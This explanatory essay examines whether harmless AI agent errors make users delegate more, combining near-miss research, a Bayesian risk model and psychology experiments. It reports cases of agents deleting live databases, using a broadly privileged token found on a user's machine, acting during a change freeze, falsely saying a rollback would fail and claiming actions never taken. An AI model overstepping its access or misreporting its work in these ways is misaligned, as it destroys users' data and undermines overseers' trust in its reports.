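# Near-miss bias and harmless AI agent errors: do mistakes that are caught or undone make people delegate more?

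## What a near-miss is and how an AI agent produces one

A near-miss is an event that could well have ended in harm but did not, at least partly by luck. Safety researchers study near-misses in hospitals, aviation, spaceflight and hurricanes because people can learn much of what they would learn from an accident, with almost none of the harm. Catherine Tinsley, who studies management at Georgetown University, writes that near-misses come before many, if not most, man-made disasters. In health care, they are between 7 and 100 times as frequent as events that harm a patient, according to the US Institute of Medicine's *Patient Safety* (2004). But people often wrongly feel safer after a near-miss because nothing bad happened. AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as editing files or sending email, now regularly make mistakes that cause no harm. It is an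 open question whether these mistakes make users more cautious or make them feel safer.

In an invented example, the owner of a small online shop asks an agent to delete some old test data. The agent deletes the live database instead, with every customer and order in it. The owner restores it from a backup within ten minutes, before anyone else notices. A week later, the owner has a similar job to assign. The owner could give the agent the same freedom as before, insist on approving each deletion, or cut off its access to the live database. The owner could also reason that the backup works, and let the agent take on more.

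The decision is about delegation, which means handing an agent a task and some freedom to decide how to do it, without approving each step. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, a study of users' complaints about agents, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) stress that this freedom is unavoidable. Users give short, vague instructions. For example, "clear out the old test data" does not name a database. The agent has to interpret the request, choose its actions and then choose how to report them, and it can make a mistake at each stage. A harmless agent error is such a mistake that causes no lasting damage, because someone or something caught it, someone undid it, or it happened to affect nothing important. Often the reason is a safeguard, which is anything designed to stop an error or undo its effect, such as a review, a test, a backup or a version history that keeps earlier states of a file.

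### How a deletion becomes a close call

The Institute of Medicine describes a near-miss as a chain of events. A failure creates a dangerous situation, in which risk is higher but nothing bad has happened yet. Official barriers, such as double checks, do not deal with the problem, but people notice it and correct it by informal means just in time.

A real event in April 2026 followed most of that chain, though it did cause harm. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor, records a 30-hour outage at PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. The event resembles the invented shop example in how the data came back.

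According to Abdelwahab's account for Railway, the company that hosted the database, the agent was trying to fix something unrelated and treated deletion as a reasonable step towards the fix (*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). It found an access token, a kind of stored password, on the user's machine. The token carried the widest permissions Railway offers, and the agent used it to send a delete command. Anyone who deleted a database through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to change their mind, but the older programming interface that the agent used ran deletions at once, with no undo. The same command also made the customer's backups look unavailable. PocketOS's founder at first understood that neither the database nor any backup was recoverable, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). However,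 Railway keeps offsite copies of customers' data in case of hardware failure or natural disaster, whether or not the customer has set up backups, and it recovered the data.

Abdelwahab argues that agents are prone to this kind of mistake because they often don't know, as a person would, that a live system and a test system are different when the same command works on both. They also tend to keep going after a mistake, whereas a person who noticed it would stop and ask for help. This account comes from the company whose interface allowed the accident, so it had some reason to emphasize the agent's role. Still, Mittal and colleagues found the same complaint often enough in Reddit posts to create a category for agents that take consequential or hard-to-reverse actions without asking.

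### Four things that can prevent the damage

The shop owner knows that nothing was lost. That outcome could have come about in several ways, which have different implications for the next mistake.

In the first case, the shop makes a backup every hour and somebody checks each month that it can be restored. The backup prevented the damage, as it was designed to.

In a variation of this story, there is no backup, but an employee happens to have the orders page open, sees the agent start on the wrong database and stops it in time to prevent the damage. *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019), a primer from AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site, includes a hospital example in which a nurse gives one patient's pills to the man in the next bed, who sees that they are not his and says so. A confused patient might have swallowed them.

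An error that no one catches can also be harmless by luck. For example, an agent might delete a database that turns out to be an outdated copy no one used. The medical equivalent in the glossary of the Betsy Lehman Center, a patient-safety agency in Massachusetts, is a patient with a penicillin allergy who receives penicillin and has no reaction.

In the last version, the live database is gone and the shop has never had a backup system. The data can be restored only because a developer happened to copy everything to a laptop that afternoon for another reason.

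US blood-safety officials have long sorted incidents in much the same way. The CDC's *NHSN Biovigilance Component Protocol v1.3.1* (2011) is a reporting manual for hospitals that give transfusions. It separates a "planned recovery", in which a standard process or a purpose-built barrier reveals the error, from an "unplanned recovery", in which someone finds it by accident. It has another category for incidents in which the blood reached the patient and caused no reaction. It has no category for errors undone by luck, presumably because nobody can reverse a transfusion. Agent errors need that category because people can often undo what software has done.

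Only the purpose-built safeguard, the hourly backup, is much evidence of future safety, because it runs whatever the agent does and so will probably be there for the next error. The employee's glance, the outdated copy and the laptop had nothing to do with the agent or with any plan of the owner's, so they may well be missing next time. In those versions the owner has learned that the agent sometimes deletes the wrong database, but almost nothing about whether the shop can survive it. *Close Calls in Cyberspace* (van Steen, Wolbers and Del-Real, 2026) makes a similar point about cyberattacks that fail for reasons such as the attacker having written the malware for a software version that the victim had not yet installed. It warns that relying on such escapes can hide weaknesses and create a false sense of security.

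Even a good safeguard is little evidence of safety from errors it doesn't cover. The hourly backup, for example, cannot recall an email the agent has sent to every customer. One successful restore is also only weak evidence that the backup will work next time.

The line between these cases is not always clear. If an employee reads every change before it takes effect, that review is a safeguard, but an employee who only looks now and then is somewhere in between. The PocketOS recovery is harder to classify. Railway designed its offsite copies for failed hardware and natural disasters, and the customer had no idea they would help. To Railway this looks like a safeguard working slightly outside its purpose, though to PocketOS's founder it was luck. When someone finds out why an escape was lucky, a deliberate safeguard can replace the luck. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the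 programming interface, so a safeguard built for this purpose would now delay the same command.

Researchers disagree on whether an error that a safeguard catches is a near-miss. In *Close encounters*, Robin Dillon counts only events in which a person had a non-trivial expectation of disaster and escaped it by chance. The Institute of Medicine also counts harm that people avoided through prevention or mitigation. The European Union's NIS2 cybersecurity directive, as van Steen and colleagues report, includes both events that someone prevented and events that did not materialize. Dillon's narrower definition is more useful for agents because it separates errors that a safeguard catches from errors that do no harm by luck. Under it, a harmless error is a near-miss if someone could undo it only because a copy happened to be on a laptop, but not if a tested backup undid it as planned.

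### Why the user often cannot tell

AHRQ PSNet describes a near-miss as indistinguishable from a preventable harmful event except for the outcome. Harmless errors can be just as hard to tell apart. If the agent in the invented case itself restores the data and reports only that the data is back, the owner cannot know whether it came from a scheduled backup or a leftover copy.

The agent's report may also be false. One of Mittal and colleagues' categories covers agents that report actions they never took. In one case an agent said it had updated 15 files, and the user later discovered that one of them had not changed. In July 2025 an agent made by the software company Replit deleted entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's live database during a freeze that was supposed to prevent any changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent then told Lemkin that rolling back to an earlier state would not work.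 Lemkin recovered the data anyway, and said afterwards that the right response would have been to challenge the agent. An agent that can wrongly report that a change can't be undone can presumably also wrongly report that it can. That mistake would be harder to notice, because a user who believes the report has no reason to check it until they need to undo the change.

People rarely investigate good outcomes. Baron and Hershey (1988) remark in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* that governments do not usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well. Dramatic escapes get attention, but Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen describe a much more common kind of near-miss in *How to Avoid Catastrophe*. These are small failures in everyday business that cause no immediate harm and that people often let pass without comment. A database failure that is fixed within ten minutes, before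 any customer complains, is a near-miss of this kind.

### One event, two readings

Two biases make such an event easy to misread. The older idea is outcome bias, which is judging a decision by how it turned out rather than by what was known when it was made. Baron and Hershey give the example of a physician who decides to perform a heart operation that kills 8 percent of patients. The decision is equally good or bad whether the patient lives or dies.

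Baron and Hershey do not rule out learning from outcomes. Someone who draws cards from an unknown deck learns something about the deck, and the shop owner is partly in that position because the owner doesn't know how often this agent confuses databases. The owner can reasonably learn from the deletion that it sometimes does. The bias begins when the owner takes the good outcome as a sign that it was wise to give the agent access to the live database.

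Near-miss bias is the tendency to treat a near-miss as a success and so feel safer about future risk than the event warrants. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, proposed it as an explanation of why organizations learn so little from close calls, and tested it on students and NASA staff. They distinguish the calculated probability of a failure from perceived risk, which is how dangerous the situation feels. Perceived risk can change while the calculated probability stays the same. For example, the shop owner might say both before and after the deletion that the agent has a 1 percent chance of wrecking something, but feel less worried about that chance afterwards.

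Dillon writes that every near-miss has "some plasticity in interpretation", so people can take it as evidence that the threat is serious or that it is irrelevant. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) distinguish between seeing a near-miss as a disaster that did not occur and seeing it as a disaster that almost happened. In *Near‐Misses and Future Disaster Preparedness*, Dillon, Tinsley and Burns (2014) connect each view to a belief about the system. Someone who thinks "it did not occur" sees the system as resilient, and someone who thinks "it almost happened" sees it as vulnerable. The two are therefore called resilient and vulnerable near-misses. These terms are a little misleading because they describe two ways of seeing an event more than two kinds of event, as an article from AIHA, a US association of workplace health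 and safety specialists, points out.

The shop owner can truthfully say "we lost the database and had it back in ten minutes", which suggests resilience, or "we were one missing backup away from losing every customer", which suggests vulnerability. What prevented the damage determines which is the better guide. The resilient reading is reasonable, at least for deletions, if the data came back from a tested hourly backup, but if it came from a copy on a laptop, the vulnerable reading is right and the resilient one is dangerous. An owner who doesn't know what prevented the damage has to guess, and Dillon notes that an escape without damage can by itself seem to imply resilience.

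### The two predictions

If near-miss bias carries over to AI agents, harmless errors would lead owners to delegate more. An owner who saw that an error did no damage would feel safer and give the agent more freedom than an owner who had never seen it fail.

Research on algorithm aversion leads to the opposite prediction. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it does better than the alternative. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named the tendency in *Algorithm Aversion* and tested it with statistical forecasts. They illustrate it with a driver who leaves the usual route to work to avoid traffic, guesses wrong and arrives 20 minutes late. Most people would shrug that off, but many would hesitate to use a GPS device again if it had made the same wrong guess. On this view, any visible error lowers delegation, so the owner who watched the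 agent delete the wrong database would delegate less to it even though there was a backup.

Neither idea was developed to explain harmless agent errors. The near-miss studies mostly concern hazards like hurricanes, or the decisions of human managers, where no machine's competence is in doubt. The driver with the faulty GPS arrives 20 minutes late and can't recover the time. In a harmless agent error, the machine clearly makes a mistake but causes no loss, so there is a case for expecting either response.

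The predictions also conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different judgments. Near-miss bias is about how dangerous the whole arrangement feels, while algorithm aversion is about confidence in the machine. The owner could easily conclude that the agent is careless but the backups are excellent, and so let the agent do more. In a survey that measured only trust in the agent, that owner would look like a case of algorithm aversion. Researchers have to look at what the owner delegates next to tell which prediction holds.

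## What a harmless error should change in an estimate of risk

To judge whether the shop owner in the invented example worries too much or too little after the deletion, we first have to work out how much worry the deletion justifies. The evidence points in two directions. March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991), in *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, pointed out that when two aircraft nearly collide, the event is evidence of danger and also evidence that pilots can avoid it. They were writing about organizations that have to learn from events so rare that they have little history to study. They suggest that such an organization can study the one event it has had in much more detail, or try to simulate events it has not had.

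Safety engineers do this systematically through accident-precursor analysis. The National Academy of Engineering's *The Accident Precursors Project* (2004) defines precursors as the conditions, events and sequences that lead up to an accident. In a near-miss, part of such a sequence occurs without the accident. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run a program to analyze precursors since 1979, according to Sattison's *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (2004). The method is appealing because precursors are far more common than accidents and leave the equipment undamaged and the witnesses unharmed.

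The academy's committee calls precursors without an accident "inherently ambiguous", an idea it credits to the risk analysts Bier and Mosleh. The precursor suggests risk, but the absence of an accident suggests safety. The committee says some people may therefore conclude, "correctly or incorrectly", that the system is less prone to accidents than they had thought. So it allows that the reassurance is sometimes justified.

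Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, reports that engineering culture in the nuclear and chemical industries has long assumed that only chance separates a near accident from an accident. She traces this assumption to a 1931 book on industrial safety. If it is true, every near accident is only bad news. The assumption fits the shop whose data survived on a developer's laptop quite well, but not the shop with a tested hourly backup.

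### Splitting the risk in two

Precursor analysts deal with the ambiguity by estimating two things separately: how often a precursor occurs, and how likely an accident is once it has occurred. The same split works for an agent:

risk of harm per task = e × m

Here e is the chance that the agent makes a serious error in a task, and m is the chance that such an error does lasting damage. If e is 1 percent and m is 50 percent, the agent does lasting damage in one task out of 200.

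A stopped error raises the estimate of e, because the agent has now made a serious error. It may also lower the estimate of m, because the error did not get through. Whether it should lower m, and by how much, depends on what stopped the error.

We can put figures on this by representing an uncertain belief about a probability as a Beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*). This treats the person holding the belief as if they had already seen *a* events of one kind and *b* of the other. The average of the distribution is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and each new observation adds one to *a* or *b*.

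### Twenty tasks and one stopped error

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose the owner's starting belief about e is Beta(1, 99), which has an average of 1 percent, as if the agent had made one serious error in 100 tasks. The owner has no idea how well the shop would stop an error, so the belief about m is Beta(1, 1), which treats every value from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely and has an average of 50 percent. The starting risk is 1 percent times 50 percent, or 0.50 percent per task.

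The agent then does 19 tasks properly and makes a serious error on a 20th, but the error does no damage. The belief about e becomes Beta(2, 118), with an average of 2/120, or 1.67 percent. The rest of the risk estimate depends on how the owner accounts for the lack of damage.

| How the owner counts the stopped error | Estimate of e | Estimate of m | Risk per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting belief, before the 20 tasks | 1.00% | 50% | 0.50% |
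| Pure luck stopped it | 1.67% | 50% | 0.83% |
| A lasting safeguard stopped it | 1.67% | 33% | 0.56% |
| Miscounted as a clean success | 0.83% | 50% | 0.42% |

If pure luck stopped the error, m stays the same and the risk rises by two thirds. This assumes the owner already knows the odds of such luck, as with a fair coin, where one head does not make the next more likely. An owner who doesn't know how often such luck occurs could take even one lucky escape as slight evidence that it is common, which would put the right figure somewhat below 0.83 percent. The copy on the laptop is poor evidence that such luck is common, because the developer has no particular reason to make another.

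If a lasting safeguard stopped the error, the belief about m becomes Beta(1, 2), and its average falls to a third. That is a large improvement from a single success, but the new belief is still very uncertain, with a one-in-four chance that the safeguard fails more often than it works. Because the estimate of e has also gone up, the overall risk ends at 0.56 percent, slightly above where it began.

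The last row of the table shows near-miss bias in numbers. The belief about e becomes Beta(1, 119), and the estimated risk falls to 0.42 percent, which is half the correct figure if luck stopped the error.

An owner can end up in that row without any error of judgment. Tamuz notes that redundant layers of protection can hide danger signals. If a test rejects an agent's bad change and the agent rewrites it before finishing, the user may see only a completed task. Definitions can also hide danger signals. In one of Tamuz's cases, air traffic controllers did not report a near miss over La Guardia Airport in New York because it did not technically fit the definition of an operational error. In another, hospital pharmacists kept m low by telephoning doctors to check prescriptions, and they kept careful records of the errors they prevented. But the pharmacy gave no feedback to the doctors or the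 people training them, so those who could have lowered e did not have the figures.

Often the owner will not know whether luck or a lasting safeguard stopped the error. An owner who thinks both causes equally likely should average the two results, which gives 0.69 percent. Finding out which it was is worth some effort, because the answer changes the estimate by more than a quarter of a percentage point, or over half the risk the owner started with.

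The table compares the estimates before and after all 20 tasks, so it combines the effect of the error with that of the 19 clean tasks. If the error came last, the clean tasks would already have lowered the estimate to 0.42 percent, and the error would then have raised it to 0.56 or 0.83 percent. Some caution after a stopped error is therefore reasonable for this owner, even when the safeguard was a good one. A small cut in delegation at that point would look like algorithm aversion, but it would be a response to a higher estimate of risk.

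### When a stopped error should reassure

Another owner has used the same agent for 1,000 tasks and has seen it make 100 serious errors. This owner's belief about e is Beta(100, 900), with an average of 10 percent. The owner has just installed a new backup system and doesn't know whether it works, so m again starts at 50 percent and the risk starts at 5.0 percent.

After 20 more tasks with one error, which the backup undoes, the estimate of e barely changes, to 101/1,020, or 9.9 percent. The estimate of m drops to one third, so the risk is now 3.3 percent. The owner already knew that the agent makes mistakes but has learned something about the backup, and is right to feel safer. An owner who counted the task with the error as an ordinary success would estimate the risk at 4.9 percent, which is too high, although the same miscount made the owner in the table overconfident.

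A rough rule explains the difference. If the belief about e is Beta(a, b), the belief about m is Beta(c, d) and errors are fairly rare, one stopped error multiplies the estimate of e by about (a + 1)/a and the estimate of m by (c + d)/(c + d + 1). The stopped error is reassuring when the product of these factors is below 1. This happens when a is larger than c + d, that is, when the owner's opinion of the agent rests on more errors than the opinion of the safeguard does. For the owner of the new backup, a was 100 and c + d was only 2. For the owner in the table, a was 1 and c + d was 2, so the estimate of e doubled while the estimate of m fell by only a third.

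The rule also shows that the small rise to 0.56 percent depends on how firmly the owner held the initial guess about the agent. If the owner had held the same 1 percent guess twice as firmly, as Beta(2, 198), the risk after the 20 tasks would have been 0.45 percent, which is lower than at the start. The owner would get the same figure by miscounting the error as a success. The two effects cancel in this way whenever a equals c + d. This is the case for an owner whose beliefs come entirely from a log of errors that also records which ones got through, so that owner can get the overall risk right just by counting harms per task.

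Even then the miscount matters, because the owner would be too optimistic about the agent and too pessimistic about the safeguard, and those misjudgments cancel only on tasks that the safeguard covers. It doesn't cover an email to every customer, so m is close to 100 percent and the risk is close to e. In the original example, the stopped deletion should raise the estimated risk of such an email from 1 percent to 1.67 percent, assuming the agent is about as error-prone with email as with databases. The owner could sensibly respond by delegating more deletions and fewer mailings.

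The more often errors are stopped before they do damage, the more it matters what stopped them. Suppose the owner in the table keeps seeing one stopped error in every 20 tasks, for a total of ten in 200. If the same safeguard stopped all ten, the estimated risk falls to 0.31 percent, even though the agent now appears to make a serious error in almost 4 percent of tasks. If luck stopped all ten, the estimated risk is 1.83 percent, about six times as high. In both cases the owner has seen no damage and has had plenty of time to get used to that.

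A harmless error can also justify more delegation if it leads someone to improve the system. After a lucky escape, the owner in the table might set up a backup that lets through only a tenth of serious errors. With e at 1.67 percent, the risk falls to 0.17 percent, a third of what it was before the error. Without the backup, delegating more would be unjustified.

Delegating more after a harmless error is therefore not in itself a bias. A higher estimated risk is also not always a reason to delegate less, because the owner has to weigh it against the value of the agent's work. If each task saves $20 of the owner's time and a harm costs $3,000, the expected loss is $15 per task at the starting risk of 0.50 percent. After a harmless error that a lasting safeguard stopped, the expected loss rises to about $17, so delegating is still worthwhile. If luck stopped the error, the expected loss rises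 to $25, which is more than the task saves, and the owner should no longer delegate it.

Bias is clearest when an owner learns that luck stopped the error, changes nothing, and then delegates more of the same work because it now feels safer. With m fixed, seeing an error can only raise the estimated risk, whatever the owner believed at the start. If a safeguard stopped the error, or what stopped it is unknown, a researcher needs to know what people believed beforehand to call their reaction a mistake. It therefore matters that Dillon and Tinsley considered Bayesian updating, the kind of belief revision used here, as an explanation of their results. They concluded that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure.

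### Where the starting beliefs come from

Much depends on the starting beliefs, which are hard to form well because a single user sees few serious errors. Nuclear plants have the same problem. Tamuz explains that the US regulator's program collects reports of serious near accidents from all plants because such events are infrequent at any one of them.

Failing to pool reports of harmless errors can have serious consequences. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, a relief valve stuck open and operators temporarily misread the signals from it, but they prevented an accident. According to the National Academy of Engineering, the plant's management documented the event and learned from it but told nobody outside. A year and a half later, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, confused the operators there and contributed to a partial meltdown.

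Pooling users' reports should help more with estimating e, the chance that an agent makes an error, than m, the chance that the error gets through. Thousands of people may use the same agent, so one user's account of a deleted database is some evidence about what the agent will do for another, at least on similar tasks. But the chance that an error gets through depends on each user's own backups, permissions and habits.

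Pooled accounts are also better at showing what can go wrong than how often. Tamuz argues that the number of incidents US pilots report through a voluntary system is not a reliable measure of how dangerous flying is, because it changes with the incentives to report. People who post about an agent's mistakes rarely say how many tasks it completed without one, and estimating e requires both numbers.

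### What the model leaves out

The formula is exact as long as m is the chance that a serious error gets through. People often measure m in some other way, for example by restoring a backup when nothing is wrong. *An application of copulas to accident precursor analysis* (1998) makes the general objection that a safety system's chance of failing under normal conditions will usually differ from its chance of failing in an accident. At PocketOS, a restore test the day before could have succeeded, because the deletion itself made the backups look unavailable.

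Safeguards can also be linked to each other. Suppose a human review and an automatic test each miss one error in ten. If the misses are independent, both will miss one error in a hundred. But if the reviewer relaxes because the test has passed, or if an agent misunderstood the task in the same way when doing it and when writing the test, double misses will be much more common. Near-misses are one of the few ways to find this out before an accident. The National Academy of Engineering committee points out that when two failures tend to occur together, precursors that involve both will turn up more often than they would if the failures were independent. Five double misses in a hundred errors would be a serious warning about the review and the test, even if a backup caught all five.

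The model also treats harm as something that either happens or doesn't, though losing an afternoon is very different from losing a company. Most of the errors that users see agents make are presumably closer to the lost afternoon. Fifty caught mistakes in formatting a spreadsheet provide a fair amount of evidence about the chance that the fifty-first gets through, but very little about the chance of losing every customer record. Risk analysts have the same difficulty with industrial disasters. *On the application of near accident data to risk analysis of major accidents* (Khakzad, Khan and Paltrinieri, 2014) proposes a Bayesian method for estimating the risk of accidents too rare for conventional statistics, using data on near accidents, which it describes as only "partially related" to the accidents themselves. An owner who treats the catching of small errors as evidence that large ones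 will be caught is assuming a closer relation than that.

The calculation also assumes that the agent stays the same from one task to the next. Developers often replace the models behind agents, sometimes without the user doing anything, and a record of e from an old version is weaker evidence about a new one. One crude correction is to count each old task as half a task. The belief Beta(2, 118) then becomes Beta(1, 59), which has the same average of 1.67 percent but changes more in response to new evidence. One more error would raise the estimate to 3.3 percent, compared with 2.5 percent under the full count.

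A safeguard's record may remain more informative than the agent's own record when the agent is updated, because the backup has not changed. But the backup has been tested only against the old version's errors. A more capable agent may make fewer of those errors and also have access to more systems, including some the backup has never covered.

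## Experiments on how people judge and act on near-misses

After the deletion, the shop owner judges how badly the agent did and then decides what work to give it next. Psychologists have studied both steps, mostly by asking people about invented situations. The evidence on how people judge is older and much stronger than the evidence on what they choose to do.

### Judging a decision by its result

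In 1988 Baron and Hershey gave 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania a list of 15 medical decisions to rate. Several concerned a heart operation that kills 8 percent of patients. A 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain, and the operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70. His physician decides to operate. The students read one version in which the operation succeeds and another, elsewhere in the list, in which the man dies. They rated each decision from 3, for clearly correct, to −3, for incorrect and inexcusable. The instructions reminded them to judge the thinking behind each decision.

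Students rated the physician's decision 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. A rating of 1 meant that the decision was correct but the opposite would have been reasonable too, and 0 meant that both were equally good. The death lowered the average rating by almost a full step on a seven-step scale. Across the seven matched pairs of cases in the list, the average gap was 0.70. Many students said they had remembered and repeated their answer to the earlier version of a case, so the gap would probably have been wider if each student had seen only one version.

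Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether they should have taken the outcome into account. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight said they had ignored it, but all four had rated the successes higher on average.

The students may have judged the physician more harshly after a death partly because they suspected the physician knew something they didn't, which could make the death a sign of carelessness. Baron and Hershey ruled this out with money gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel, where nobody in the story could have known more than the students did. In one gamble, a man turns down a certain $200 for an 80 percent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, where higher is better, students rated his choice 7.5 on average when he won and −6.5 when he lost.

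People were more willing to let the decision maker decide for them when the outcome was good, which is the result closest to delegation. If this holds for AI agents, users would give an agent more freedom after a run of good outcomes, even when they can see that its choices were reckless.

This well-known finding was based on only twenty students, but it has held up. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) registered their plan in advance and repeated the heart case online with 692 people. Each person read only one version and had to answer questions about it correctly, including one on the death rate, before rating the decision. Ratings after success and failure differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual ratings are spread. This gap is large for a psychology experiment and larger than the 0.21 to 0.53 in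 the original. Even people who said that outcomes should not count showed a gap of 0.64, but that group was small enough that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.21 to 1.08.

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of survey answers from 2,058 Americans, includes a stricter test in which the two operations carry different risks. The operation that succeeds has a death rate of 8 percent, and the one that fails has a death rate of 2 percent. The physician whose patient died had made the safer choice given what the physicians knew beforehand, but people rated the other physician's decision higher. They did so again about four weeks later, although this second round is more a check on consistency than a new replication, because the same people read the same version.

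Baron and Hershey offer several reasons for the bias. Judging decisions by their results is usually a good rule, and people may apply it too widely. An outcome also draws attention to some arguments over others. A death on the operating table brings to mind the 8 percent risk of death, while a recovery brings to mind the extra years of life. Baron and Hershey asked 41 other students how important various arguments were. The answers shifted with the outcome in this way when a physician had chosen the surgery, but not reliably when the patient had chosen it or when the decision was about medical tests, so attention can be only part of the explanation.

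Near-misses test this idea because they end well but make the danger obvious. If outcome bias came only from what the outcome brings to mind, people should judge a near-miss rather harshly.

### A project manager who got lucky

In their first study, Dillon and Tinsley asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose mission ended in success, a near-miss or failure. In the scenario, which Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen describe in *How to Avoid Catastrophe*, the manager of an unmanned spacecraft skips investigating a possible design flaw because the schedule is tight. In the successful version, the spacecraft launches without trouble and sends back its data. In the near-miss, the flaw causes a problem, but the spacecraft can still transmit because the sun happens to be in the right position. In the failure, the sun is in the wrong position and the mission is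 lost.

The raters scored the lucky manager about the same as the successful one, and both significantly higher than the manager who lost the spacecraft. People at NASA, who work with such decisions, rated the managers much as students did.

All three managers made the same decision on the same information, so by Baron and Hershey's standard they deserve the same rating. But the near-miss, unlike the success, shows that the flaw was real and that the investigation might have found it. A rater who was unsure how serious the flaw was could reasonably rate the lucky manager lower than the successful one.

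People's ratings depended on the position of the sun, and neither view justifies that. Raters who cared only about the decision should have marked nobody down, while those who cared about the flaw should have marked down both the lucky manager and the unlucky one, because the flaw was equally real in both cases.

If users rated agents in this way, an agent that deleted the live database would be rated about as highly as one that deleted the right data, provided a copy on a laptop allowed the database to be restored. That would be surprising, because research on algorithm aversion predicts that the visible mistake would count heavily against the agent. However, the manager's decision is easy to excuse, since people often skip checks under time pressure and many raters may have thought they would do the same. Deleting the wrong database looks more like a blunder than a judgment call, and users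 may be less forgiving of blunders, even harmless ones.

Dillon and Tinsley see the lenient ratings as a lost opportunity, because neither the manager nor the organization has any reason to change. The obvious remedy would be to hold managers to account for near-misses, but managers who expect blame for a close call have a reason to keep quiet about it.

### Driving into a sandstorm

In their second set of studies, Dillon and Tinsley asked people to make a choice, because a generous rating does harm only when someone acts on it. Participants operated a simulated Mars rover and entered its activities for each day on a screen. The screens in the online supplement include buttons for more information, wheel-damage estimates and, for students, a description of what they could earn.

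According to Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen, participants learned on the second day that there was a 95 percent chance of a severe sandstorm, which would have a 40 percent chance of causing a catastrophic wheel failure. They could drive on or wait. Only half of them also learned that the rover had come through past sandstorms undamaged.

About three quarters of the people who knew about the earlier escapes chose to drive. In the other group, 13 percent did.

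Dillon and Tinsley attribute the difference to perceived risk: the near-miss information made the storm feel less threatening, and people who felt less threatened drove. They suggest that this feeling comes from associative thinking, while the calculated probability comes from rule-based thinking. Associative thinking works by similarity and habit, so a few stories that link sandstorms with safe arrivals are enough to change the feeling. Rule-based thinking uses the stated figures, which the stories don't change. They present this explanation as speculation, and other experiments would be needed to show that two separate processes are at work.

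Baron and Hershey had mentioned, but not directly tested, another possible explanation that would fit the rover case. People may treat luck as a lasting personal trait, and so think that someone who has escaped before is likely to escape again. A rover that has survived several storms could easily seem lucky, or simply tough.

### Could the drivers have been right?

If the rover really is tough, driving is less foolish than it looks. Past safe drives through sandstorms are evidence of how well the wheels stand up to sand. A sensible person would take them into account, but would still have to decide how much weight to give them.

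On the stated figures, driving has a 38 percent chance of wrecking the wheels (95 percent times 40 percent). A participant who treats the 40 percent as a known probability, like the odds on a fair roulette wheel, has nothing to learn from earlier drives and should stay at 38 percent. One who treats it as an estimate should revise it, by an amount that depends on how much evidence seems to support it. The table uses the Beta distributions introduced earlier and assumes, for illustration, that the rover has come through three severe storms.

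| Evidence that seems to lie behind the 40 percent | Chance of wheel failure in a severe storm, after three safe drives | Risk of driving that day |
|---|---|---|
| As much as one storm | 10% | 9.5% |
| As much as ten storms | 31% | 29% |
| As much as fifty storms | 38% | 36% |

In the middle row, three safe drives lower the risk from 38 to 29 percent. For that alone to explain the results, about six in ten participants would have to accept a 29 percent chance of losing the rover but refuse a 38 percent chance. It seems unlikely that so many people's limits fall within such a narrow range. The explanation is much more plausible in the top row, because plenty of people might accept a 9.5 percent chance and refuse a 38 percent one. But these participants would have to trust a figure from the mission's own briefing hardly more than a guess.

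Participants' choices alone cannot show whether the near-miss group made a mistake, because that also depends on what they believed. Dillon and Tinsley's best argument that the group did is therefore their conclusion that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. Someone who still believes that probability is 40 percent, but drives because it no longer feels dangerous, cannot defend the choice as something learned from the earlier drives.

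The argument has a weakness, because the split between feeling and number may come partly from how the experiment asked about them. People who have just read that a storm destroys the wheels 40 percent of the time may repeat that number when asked for a probability, even if they privately doubt it. They could then express their doubts in the only other answer available, by saying that the drive does not feel so risky. Repeating the briefing's number would look like rule-based thinking, even though people might be doing it out of politeness.

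The comparison group is a separate problem. Its participants knew nothing about the rover's earlier drives, so the experiment compares a reassuring record with no record. It does not show that people treat a near-miss differently from an ordinary success, or that they would have driven less if the earlier storms had slightly damaged the rover. For the shop owner, the useful comparison would be between an owner who has seen the agent make a mistake that was undone and one who has seen it work without mistakes. The rover experiment can't provide this comparison because the rover never makes a mistake; the danger comes from the weather, and surviving the storm makes the rover look good.

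This difference probably matters a great deal. When a rover survives a storm, people learn something good about the machine and nothing bad. When a backup undoes an agent's deletion, they also learn something bad about the agent. People might therefore feel safer after the storm but not after the deletion, without being inconsistent.

### Insurance, evacuation and computer security

*Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) studied household decisions rather than the Mars scenario used in earlier experiments. In the first study, people who had information about earlier near-misses were less likely to buy flood insurance than people who did not. This was true of both the general public and people with a particular interest in risk and natural disasters. A press release on Newswise describes the second group as experts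 in those fields and adds that some participants bought no insurance.

The second study was about whether to evacuate before a hurricane. The researchers varied the stated probability of hurricane damage, and the near-miss information still had a strong effect, so the rover result is less likely to have depended on the particular numbers used. People may still have updated their estimates of the probability, since they can doubt a low figure as easily as a high one.

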